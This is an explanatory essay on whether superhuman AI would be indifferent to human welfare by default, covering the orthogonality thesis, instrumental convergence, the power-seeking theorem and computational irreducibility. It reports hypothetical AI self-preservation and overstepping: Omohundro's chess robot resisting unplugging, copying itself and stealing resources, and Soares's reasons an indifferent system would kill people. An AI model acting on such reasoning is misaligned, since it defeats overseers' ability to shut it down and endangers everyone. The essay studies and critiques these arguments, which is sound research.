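# Whether advanced AI would be indifferent to human welfare by default, and what computational irreducibility has to do with it

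## What the question asks

Default indifference is the hypothesis that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people would pursue goals that give no weight to human welfare, unless its developers made a special and successful effort to prevent this. Since the 2000s, writers on AI risk have used this hypothesis to argue that such a system could cause disaster without any ill will toward people. Critics doubt that a system's goals are so independent of its intelligence, or point out that today's systems learn from human writing and may pick up human concerns from it. The dispute is part of the study of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

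### Origins of the argument

The earliest of the texts that shaped the debate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 in an Oxford University Press collection on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and is now the best-known pessimist in the field, but his conclusion in this chapter was fairly modest. He argued that people predict what other minds will do by consulting their own. This works for other humans, whose minds are nearly the same, but there is no reason to trust it for an AI, because human minds are a tiny fraction of all possible minds. So we can't assume that an AI will be friendly because it is intelligent, or assume that it will be unfriendly. Yudkowsky used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy"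 for inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. His first example was the argument that we should not build AI because a powerful one could wipe out humanity. The danger he described was that researchers would build a powerful AI while wrongly believing it to be friendly.

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) titled "Is the default outcome doom?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons to expect catastrophe. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarizes the argument. The first superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage over all rivals. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would find the same means useful,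 especially acquiring resources. People are made of matter that such a system could use, and they depend on resources it could also use. Bostrom concluded that the system might well have both the power and a reason to act in ways that would wipe out humanity.

When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, real AI systems existed, and the two based much of their argument on how developers make them. Their conclusion was also much firmer than the earlier warning against guessing. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) judges its central thesis unproven and recalls Yudkowsky telling a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI.

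### Goals and training

In this literature, a system pursues a goal if it steers towards some outcomes across varied circumstances. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. If the friend lived on the other side of town, they would still end up at the airport by a different series of turns. A clockwork toy that happens to walk to the door has no goal in this sense, because it would walk into the wall if someone turned it round.

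The definition does not involve feelings. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chess engine Stockfish as "wanting" to win, meaning only that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits openings. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. For Stockfish, protecting its queen is an instrumental goal because doing so tends to win games.

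Nobody wrote a goal like Stockfish's into the large language models that now dominate AI. A large language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that together determine how it turns an input text into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program feeds the model passages of human text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). The program then checks which word really came next and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words. To predict the next word in a chess commentary or a quarrel between lovers, a model has to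 learn something about chess or lovers as well as grammar. *Assistant axis*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes pre-training as the stage at which a model learns to simulate heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers.

Such a model does little but continue text, so developers go on to post-training. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the host describes the steps. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model learns to predict those preferences. Its predictions serve as scores for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Soares adds a newer step, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning to solve, say,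 a mathematics problem, and training reinforces the chains that end in a correct solution. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as producing many characters, called personas. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to.

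Developers choose the selected objective, which is the score that training uses to keep some versions of a system and discard others. The learned objective is whatever the finished system steers towards, if it steers towards anything. Developers don't enter it into the weights; it results from billions of small adjustments that no one follows individually. Kraus remarks that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares think that goals will appear anyway, because training a system to succeed at hard tasks amounts to training it to want things, in the Stockfish sense. Companies are also building agents that act in more autonomous, goal-directed ways, because customers will pay for them.

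### Indifference and its neighbours

Indifference means giving human welfare no weight as an end. A little notation helps to separate it from other attitudes. Suppose a system ranks possible outcomes by the score

G + w × H,

where H measures how well people fare, G measures everything else the system steers towards, and w is the weight on human welfare. Real systems are unlikely to keep such a tidy sum, but the distinctions carry over.

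An indifferent system gives human welfare no weight in its decisions (w = 0). The Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* retells Bostrom's illustration of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It takes over the world's resources to make them, and humanity dies out.

For a hostile system, w is negative. It would make an effort to hurt people who were not in its way, for instance by hunting down survivors on an island it had no other use for. The paper-clip maker would go to the island only to get iron or to stop the survivors from interfering.

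Slight concern means that w is positive but small. AI Frontiers gives the example of orangutans, whose habitat people destroy because they want the land, not out of malice. This is a good example of harm without malice, but strictly it does not show indifference, because most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, other things being equal. They just want other things more.

A system that cares about a distorted version of welfare fails in a different way. Its w may be large, but its H is something that only resembles human welfare. Suppose programmers give a system the final goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. In an example of Bostrom's that IEET repeats, the system instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the difference between a small w and a wrong H. In the book's online supplement, under the heading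 *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they deny that having some humanlike values is like having the full set at a low weight. A system with the full set at a low weight might give people a small part of the universe to enjoy, whereas one with a few humanlike drives might preserve humanity only after changing it to suit those drives.

The phrase "as an end" also matters in the definition. Owners with no affection for horses once fed and sheltered them because horses did useful work. The horse population fell dramatically when cars arrived, and Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us* that the remaining horses are there because some people care about them. A system with w = 0 could likewise treat people well for as long as it needed their help or they could switch it off. Its good conduct would be real, but it would not show whether the system valued human welfare as an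 end.

### Three meanings of "by default"

People who say AI would be indifferent by default may mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

One is the counting claim that most of the goals a mind could have leave out human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim of this type in another part of the supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, where they write that "most possible minds" do not value a universe with room for many kinds of mind.

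Another meaning of "by default" is what would happen if developers used their current methods and made no special, successful effort to change the outcome. This report uses the phrase in that sense unless it says otherwise. The definition says "successful" because a developer who tries to instil concern for people and fails is still in the default case. Current methods include ordinary post-training, since without it the claim would be about raw text predictors, which few people use.

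The remaining claim is a forecast of what developers will produce, given their efforts, the laws they work under and what they learn along the way.

Even if only a tiny fraction of possible outcomes are good, a method can reliably produce good ones. Yudkowsky gives an example, though he uses it for another purpose. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms of a Toyota Corolla make a working car, yet a Toyota factory turns out working cars all day because its methods do not draw arrangements at random. Counting possible outcomes cannot settle whether AI training resembles the factory or the random draw, because that depends on how training works. Anthropic's researchers think it resembles the factory in one respect. Their *Persona selection model* says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default", and that the company would not know how to train an assistant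 that was not human-like. This claim about current methods suggests that alien goals are less likely, but it does not show that AI would care about human welfare, since plenty of human-like characters do not.

A claim about what current methods produce is also different from a forecast of what developers will build. Kraus lists reasons why the world might not get an indifferent system even if current methods yield them: engineers can pause training and test what they have, companies must sell useful products and obey laws, and AI systems may help with alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Conversely, if current methods gave every assistant a real concern for people, some developer might still train that concern away for a military customer.

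Soares told Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would be a death sentence if people built it with "anything remotely like modern methods", and the book sets the same condition. He and Yudkowsky want humanity to build superintelligence someday, once it has learned far more, and they accept that a system could in principle be motivated to do what people mean. Their claim is about methods, and it becomes a forecast when they add that developers are racing ahead without better ones. Bostrom's title leaves the meaning open, but the objection that careful programmers would give a system only benevolent goals disputes a forecast.

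### The argument in five premises

Different writers arrange the argument differently. Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Intelligence does not bring concern for humans with it.
2. Training does not reliably instil the goal it selects for.
3. Most goals that could result give human welfare no weight.
4. A powerful system with such a goal would harm people.
5. Slight concern would not save them.

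The conclusion is that a powerful AI system built with current methods would be disastrous for people unless a special effort to prevent this succeeded.

If the first premise is true, a system could be brilliant and uncaring, but the premise doesn't establish how likely that is. The Quanta columnist rejects even this limited claim because, in humans at least, intelligence is bound up with goals, values and social surroundings.

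Premise 2 rules out the obvious remedy of training AI directly to care about human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares support it mainly with the example of evolution. Evolution selected for ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it left their descendants with a sweet tooth that can be satisfied by sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. Soares distinguishes two difficulties. Developers may choose a target they would regret hitting, or they may choose a good target and get a system that pursues something else. He considers the second more pressing for present technology.

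A miss can be narrow, so the argument needs premise 3 to get from a missed target to a wide miss. Premise 3 is a counting claim about the goals that training could produce, rather than all conceivable goals. Even with that restriction, it gives a probability only if we also assume something about which of those goals training favours.

The word "powerful" matters in Premise 4 because an indifferent system that could not overcome opposition might do only limited damage. Bostrom argued separately that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power, and that billions of people, perhaps with billions of other AI agents, might oppose it.

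The argument needs premise 5 only if the system is not strictly indifferent to human welfare. The premise is there for anyone who finds it implausible that the system would give human welfare exactly zero weight, and who expects a trace of concern to survive training.

If someone gives each of the first four premises a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of a disaster through strict indifference is about 41 per cent. That is far below Yudkowsky's figure but far above any risk that people knowingly accept from a technology, so showing that the argument is inconclusive is not very reassuring.

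### Where computational irreducibility enters

Computational irreducibility does not appear in any of the five premises. The term comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, and describes a process whose outcome nobody can find with substantially less work than running it step by step. It bears on what people can know about an AI system in advance, not directly on what the system would want. Both sides can therefore use the idea, as they did when Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated AI risk in 2024. If people can learn what a system will do only by running it, they cannot certify beforehand that it will go on caring about people. But the same limit would seem to apply to predictions of doom.

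Yudkowsky addressed a related problem in his early chapter. A 1953 theorem implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program correctly performs even simple multiplication. The theorem is about all programs, whereas irreducibility concerns the work needed to predict a particular process. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose a design they understand and don't need to judge arbitrary programs. The airport drive suggests another approach, which is to predict the destination without predicting the turns. Neither approach is easy to apply to a large language model. Its developers did not choose weights they understood, and predicting the destination requires knowing the model's goal, which premise 2 puts in doubt.

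## Whether intelligence brings concern for humans with it

Premise 1 rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and gave its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and a possible mind at almost every point.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone can be very good at these and still lack good sense about what is worth doing. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but the man could still be a superb planner.

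Bostrom's wording, "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal", allows for some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), a longer defence of the thesis by a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, adds goals so complex that writing one down would take five planets' worth of material. These exceptions have nothing to do with ethics, and Armstrong sets such cases aside, though he concedes that they make the thesis false if taken literally.

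Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi for ever, and the paperclip maximiser, which became the standard test case.

### What the thesis does and does not claim

The weak form of the thesis is only that such minds are possible. Bostrom states this form and warns in a footnote that a logically possible combination may not be easy to build in practice. Armstrong defends much the same claim, that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with almost any final goal.

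According to the strong form, a mind with a strange goal is also no harder to build than an equally capable mind with a familiar one. Armstrong comes close to this when he argues that, if people can build human-level AI at all, there is "extremely little constraint" on the goals they could give it. In 2012, however, Bostrom expected an AI with a simple goal like counting sand to be easier to make than one with human-like values. The Anthropic researchers who call human-like behaviour the default believe roughly the opposite about their own models.

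*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence that serves every goal equally well has to be fully general, which takes a great deal of resources, whereas a specialised system can reuse its work on recurring patterns. Real designs will therefore fall between full generality and full specialisation, with abilities and goals partly tied together. If so, some goals require fewer resources than others at a given level of ability, but kindness isn't necessarily among them.

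A further claim is that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated among the systems people actually build. Showing that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, or that such combinations are easy to build, would not establish this. Armstrong notes that great scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. These examples are weak evidence that brilliance does not make people good, because Armstrong picked them to make the point. With AI, a correlation could appear even if intelligence had no effect on goals, because the companies that build the most capable systems also decide how to train them.

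### Why a better reasoner need not want better things

The main argument for the weak form goes back to David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A desire has to come from somewhere as well. Decision theory makes the same separation. In the standard model, an agent scores each available action by

the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome),

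and takes the action with the highest score. P is the probability the agent assigns to an outcome, and U is how much it values that outcome. More intelligence means more accurate probabilities and a better search through the possible actions. Neither of these alters U.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is considering whether to melt down a railway bridge that commuters use. A less intelligent version counts the steel and goes ahead. A more intelligent version works out that the bridge also carries ore trains to its factory, so melting it would lose more paperclips than the steel would make, and leaves it standing. Intelligence has changed the decision and happened to spare the commuters. But if the bridge carried only commuters, learning that melting it would kill them would not change how the maximiser rated its options, unless their deaths affected the supply of paperclips.

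In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip-maximizing machine considering whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so the machine usually keeps its goal. In one of Häggström's exceptions, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine then rewrites its own goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

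The formula contains no rule for changing U, but it doesn't exclude changes either. So although the argument shows that better reasoning does not force a goal to improve, the goal might still drift for other reasons.

Armstrong argues that a highly capable machine could be built to pursue an arbitrary goal. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Computer scientists have defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that pursues whatever reward it receives as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with similarly impossible resources that is given a goal and asked to design a practical machine with the same goal. Anyone who thinks the practical machine is impossible must believe that this agent would fail to design it, and that a human society with a million years and every incentive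 would fail too.

Another of his arguments concerns an oracle, an AI that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Anyone who had one could connect it to a simpler program with any goal at all. The program would query the oracle about the consequences of each possible action and pick the one that best served its goal, and together the two would be a superintelligence with that goal. To deny this, one has to hold that only systems with certain goals can predict well.

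*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint, criticizes the use of AIXI. How well AIXI performs depends on the abstract computer chosen to interpret its programs, and a bad choice can make it behave arbitrarily badly. Its intelligence therefore depends on its embodiment. This is a fair objection to treating AIXI as pure intelligence to which any goal can be added, but a weaker one to the oracle argument, which requires only a good predictor of some kind.

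### If moral truths could motivate

Many people first respond to the paperclip maximiser by saying that anything so clever would realise it was doing wrong. Häggström identifies three claims that must all be true for this response to work. There must be objective moral facts (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them (which he calls moral cognitivism), and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he admits that it would defeat his own argument about paperclips, which assumes that a very intelligent agent could have a stable paperclip goal.

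Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This reply defines intelligence narrowly, which is legitimate if the worry is about what powerful planners might do. Yudkowsky went further in a statement that the economist Caplan (2016) quotes, making the falsity of moral internalism part of the thesis. Caplan was unsure about the jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

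Even a machine that found the moral truth and obeyed it might not be safe for people. Suppose the truth is that only pleasure matters. As Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*, the machine would then have reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, since human brains surely aren't the most efficient way to produce it. He suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure, though a machine compelled to follow the moral truth might not agree to it.

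### Two kinds of intelligence

People who warn about AI combine the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think each claim is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that no single reading makes both true.

Müller and Cannon argue that a system would need general intelligence like ours, only more of it, to escape control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. They argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which finds the means to a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the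 problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine an enormously powerful Go program. People who fear such a program think it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

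Häggström replies that the program could think any of these thoughts but would accept only the true ones, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then nothing is more important than winning. If it means important for human happiness, the program can agree that some things are more important than winning and still play to win, because human happiness is not its goal. The example of the general doesn't really support the objection either, because she gives up the battle to win the war, which was her goal all along.

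Müller and Cannon anticipated such replies. They think that anyone who assumes that no goal is better than any other, or that an AI might have moral insight without the motivation to act on it, needs to defend that assumption separately. They have a point, since Häggström's reply depends on the system having a definite final goal. He doubts that humans have one, and suggests that we are flexible because we don't know clearly what we want. A language model might be in a similar position. Reflection could then change what it pursues, but not necessarily in people's favour.

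Häggström, following Armstrong's suggestion, pictures a system's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the system reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but would always end at the same place if the moral realist is right. There may also be a moderate number of places where it can settle, in which case developers would need to find a good one and start the system close to it.

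### Whether real minds acquire the two together

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, raises a more practical objection in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values, though he grants that in theory an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have arbitrarily stupid values. He says mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more emotional warmth, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals because their greater intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves.

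Social life can also explain the animal evidence. Mammals nurse their young, and many live in groups, so natural selection would have favored both warmth and social intelligence. Bostrom similarly wrote that an intelligent social species might well show loyalty to its group and concern for reputation, but that an artificial mind need not. If compassion came from social life, an intelligent system without that history might lack it.

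Goertzel also argues that language models show values and intelligence to be intertwined, because training can influence how the models behave. This example seems to be evidence against that claim. If developers can change a model's values through training without making it much more or less capable, then values and intelligence can vary separately. The example better supports his claim that people can teach values to machines.

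His argument about how AI comes into existence is stronger. He says that nobody is going to pick a mind at random, and that people will build systems with some version of human values, to serve at least some humans. Armstrong had also expected designers to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. They disagree about how much reassurance this offers, which depends on whether developers hit the target.

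### Wolfram's view that ethics is a choice

Wolfram thinks there is no moral truth for an AI to find. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, given at a New York University conference in 2016, he said that one can list goals just as one can list programs, and that there is "no abstract way to choose between them". People can choose because they have a particular biology and history. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) writes that AIs could follow many different ethical principles, and that which ones they should follow is "basically just a choice".

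Asking an AI to copy people would still require someone to choose what it should copy. Copying what people do would include their crimes, and copying what they aspire to would require deciding whose aspirations counted. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* transcribes, Wolfram suggested drawing up a couple of hundred principles for people to pick from, one of which might be that an AI must always have an owner.

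This supports premise 1. If there is no correct ethics, no amount of intelligence will discover it, and a system's concern for people has to come from somewhere else, such as its training. But Wolfram mostly asserts that there is no right answer, rather than proving it. He concludes from Gödel's theorem that no finite list of ethical principles could settle every case. The theorem applies first to arithmetic, though, and most mathematicians still believe that statements about whole numbers are true or false. A moral realist can likewise believe that ethical statements are true or false, even if no finite list of principles settles them all.

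One reader of the interview, a follower of Kant, objected that philosophers have already found the basic moral rule and that developers only need to give it to the AI. Even on this view, people have to supply the rule, and the reader called getting the AI to follow it an unsolved engineering problem. So one can reject Wolfram's view of ethics and still accept premise 1.

In *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, Wolfram (2023) says that AIs left to themselves would mostly do things that humans "don't connect with, or care about". This remark concerns what interests people and leaves open how the AIs would treat them. He compares AIs to nature, which has no intentions towards us and which we mostly manage to live alongside. He also expects many AIs with no overall winner, because for any achievement, some other possible system would do better. He allows that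 this balance may not hold in the short term, and that concentrating AI in a few systems is dangerous. In effect, he accepts the first premise and doubts the fourth, that a powerful and indifferent system would harm people.

### What follows about likelihood

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then rely on it as though it showed that hostile AI was likely. Armstrong's own aim was limited. He explained in an online version of *General purpose intelligence* that he wanted philosophers who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality to argue for that view instead of assuming it. He saw the thesis mainly as a warning to AI designers that they would have to work at giving a system good goals. The weak form justifies that warning, because it rules out any guarantee that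 a very intelligent system will be benevolent. But it doesn't show how likely benevolence is, and it would still be true if every advanced AI that people ever built cared about them.

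## Whether indifference would lead to harm

Premise 4 is that a powerful system strictly indifferent to human welfare would still harm people through what it did to pursue its other goals.

### Why different goals call for the same means

The argument goes back to a 2008 conference talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal was to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he argued, the robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would resist even without a fear of death, because it chooses whichever plan leads to the most chess and it can't play once unplugged. Extra computers and energy would let it play more, and its goal gives it no reason to care who goes without them.

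Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns without any urge to do so, because they want to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. In his instrumental convergence thesis, he names five widely useful means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Häggström's paperclip machine fits the thesis because it usually kept its goal in order to make more paperclips.

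Bostrom attached conditions to most of these instrumental goals. Staying in existence helps only with a goal that extends into the future. Intelligence uses resources, and some agents can do without it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Resources are the most widely useful, at least to a system with advanced technology. Even a system that cared only about what happened on its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to work out better plans. Self-copying space probes would make that matter easy to obtain.

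### From indifference to death

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares gives three reasons why a completely indifferent and very capable system would kill everyone.

An indifferent AI might destroy living things for the energy they contain. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Even with access to the sun and the asteroids, the system would gain by harvesting the biosphere too, as long as it got out more energy than it used to collect it. Many people object that it might as well leave the Earth alone because the sun and the asteroids have far more to offer, but it could harvest them all. Surrounding the sun with collectors would also kill us, because the Earth would freeze.

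Another reason an indifferent AI might harm people is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which could threaten the first even if humanity alone did not. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them, especially if they were trying to avoid being watched. One commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive.

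The remaining reason concerns trade. Soares thinks people leave some cows alive largely because they can't yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful. A system that could rearrange human atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needed no payment, would gain nothing by keeping the humans.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have asked how much a system would gain. He thought people were more likely to die from the by-products of very fast industrial growth than from the sun being covered, and he estimated that killing people would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the system's total resources. Even a slight reason to spare people could outweigh a gain that small. A strictly indifferent system has no such reason of its own, so a tiny gain is enough for it to kill people, provided that doing so yields more than it uses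 up.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent rank outcomes by

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ,

where each term depends only on the final state of one region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. Let people live in such a region. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action there that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some more, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent uses only spare resources for it, adding a cheap lunch to its plan never lowers U. If the extra resources make something better possible in another region, U goes up. The agent would trade with the people in the region only for as long as trade brought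 in more than force.

The proof is admittedly not difficult, but it makes the assumptions explicit. It assumes that the agent finds the best of all feasible plans and that the region offers something the agent can take without a lasting loss. The second assumption is less likely to hold if people there could put up a serious fight.

### The power-seeking theorem

Another approach is to leave the goal open and ask how many possible goals would make a given action the best one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite number of states, some actions available in each, and a rule for where each action leads. A reward function represents the goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward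 as possible.

In the smallest example, an agent has two choices. The first switches it off, which is a permanent end state. The second takes it to a junction, where it can choose between two other permanent end states. The reward for being off is X, and the rewards in the other two end states are Y and Z. If the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future, the rewards along the way make no difference, so it should head for the end state with the highest reward.

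Now draw X, Y and Z independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so

P(X is larger than both Y and Z) = 1/3.

The second choice is therefore best two times in three. If it led to n end states instead of two, it would be best with probability n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 end states. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where dying at once leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

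Their theorem holds even if the rewards are not drawn independently. An agent that gets a reward of 5 for being off, and 1 and 0 for the other two end states, would switch itself off. But the same three rewards can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and being off gets the 5 in only two of them. Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that if the long-run outcomes open after one choice include a copy of those open after another, then for any starting set of rewards, at least as many of the possible assignments favour the first choice as favour the second.

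They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, and a state with a free choice between two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. More power is not always better, though. In one of their examples, one route can lead to any of three end states and the other to only two of those three. The first route has more power, but it takes longer to reach the two shared end states, so it is optimal only when the third is best, which happens one time in three.

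The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world whose state it can observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, and that being off is a single state it can't leave. "Most" goals means most ways of reshuffling a goal's rewards among states, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that real designers try to specify a good reward, which makes some reshufflings more likely than others, and that training rarely produces optimal policies. They only conjecture that optimal agents would pile up resources at the expense of others, and they write that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

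### How much the counting shows

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that a means would help with many goals with the claim that an agent with those goals is likely to pursue it. Having a billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take a long time and he might fail. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on such drawbacks and on the alternatives. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the milk. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the related objection that the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and the leading accounts do not support the version of the thesis that implies danger.

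Gallow tests what is left of the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or allow more choices later. The example with three end states shows the last of these biases.

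However, a bias towards options that open up more later choices isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose that Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and that whenever she survives she faces the same choice again. She will probably play, because playing opens up more later choices. Wiping out humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

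Much of this depends on what "random" means. Sia's desires are about complete ways the world could go, with no pattern among them, so she may rank a world with a million paperclips above one with a million and one for no reason. More resources don't particularly help with desires like that. The goals in Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples have a pattern, since more chess or more digits of pi is always better, and they favour acquiring resources much more strongly than the biases Gallow finds. The conclusion therefore depends on which goals training produces. Gallow accepts random desires only for the sake of argument. He finds it plausible that training an AI for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

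A more recent critique, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), focuses on the theorem. It argues that even if power is useful to many agents, and many will pursue some of it, it doesn't follow that they will pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' result is mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without taking over the world. By their definition, an agent also gains power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be benign, such as saving the whales.

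Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has more states than the rest of the environment, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either that is true, and developers have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case, we can't predict much about what agents will do from the number of states.

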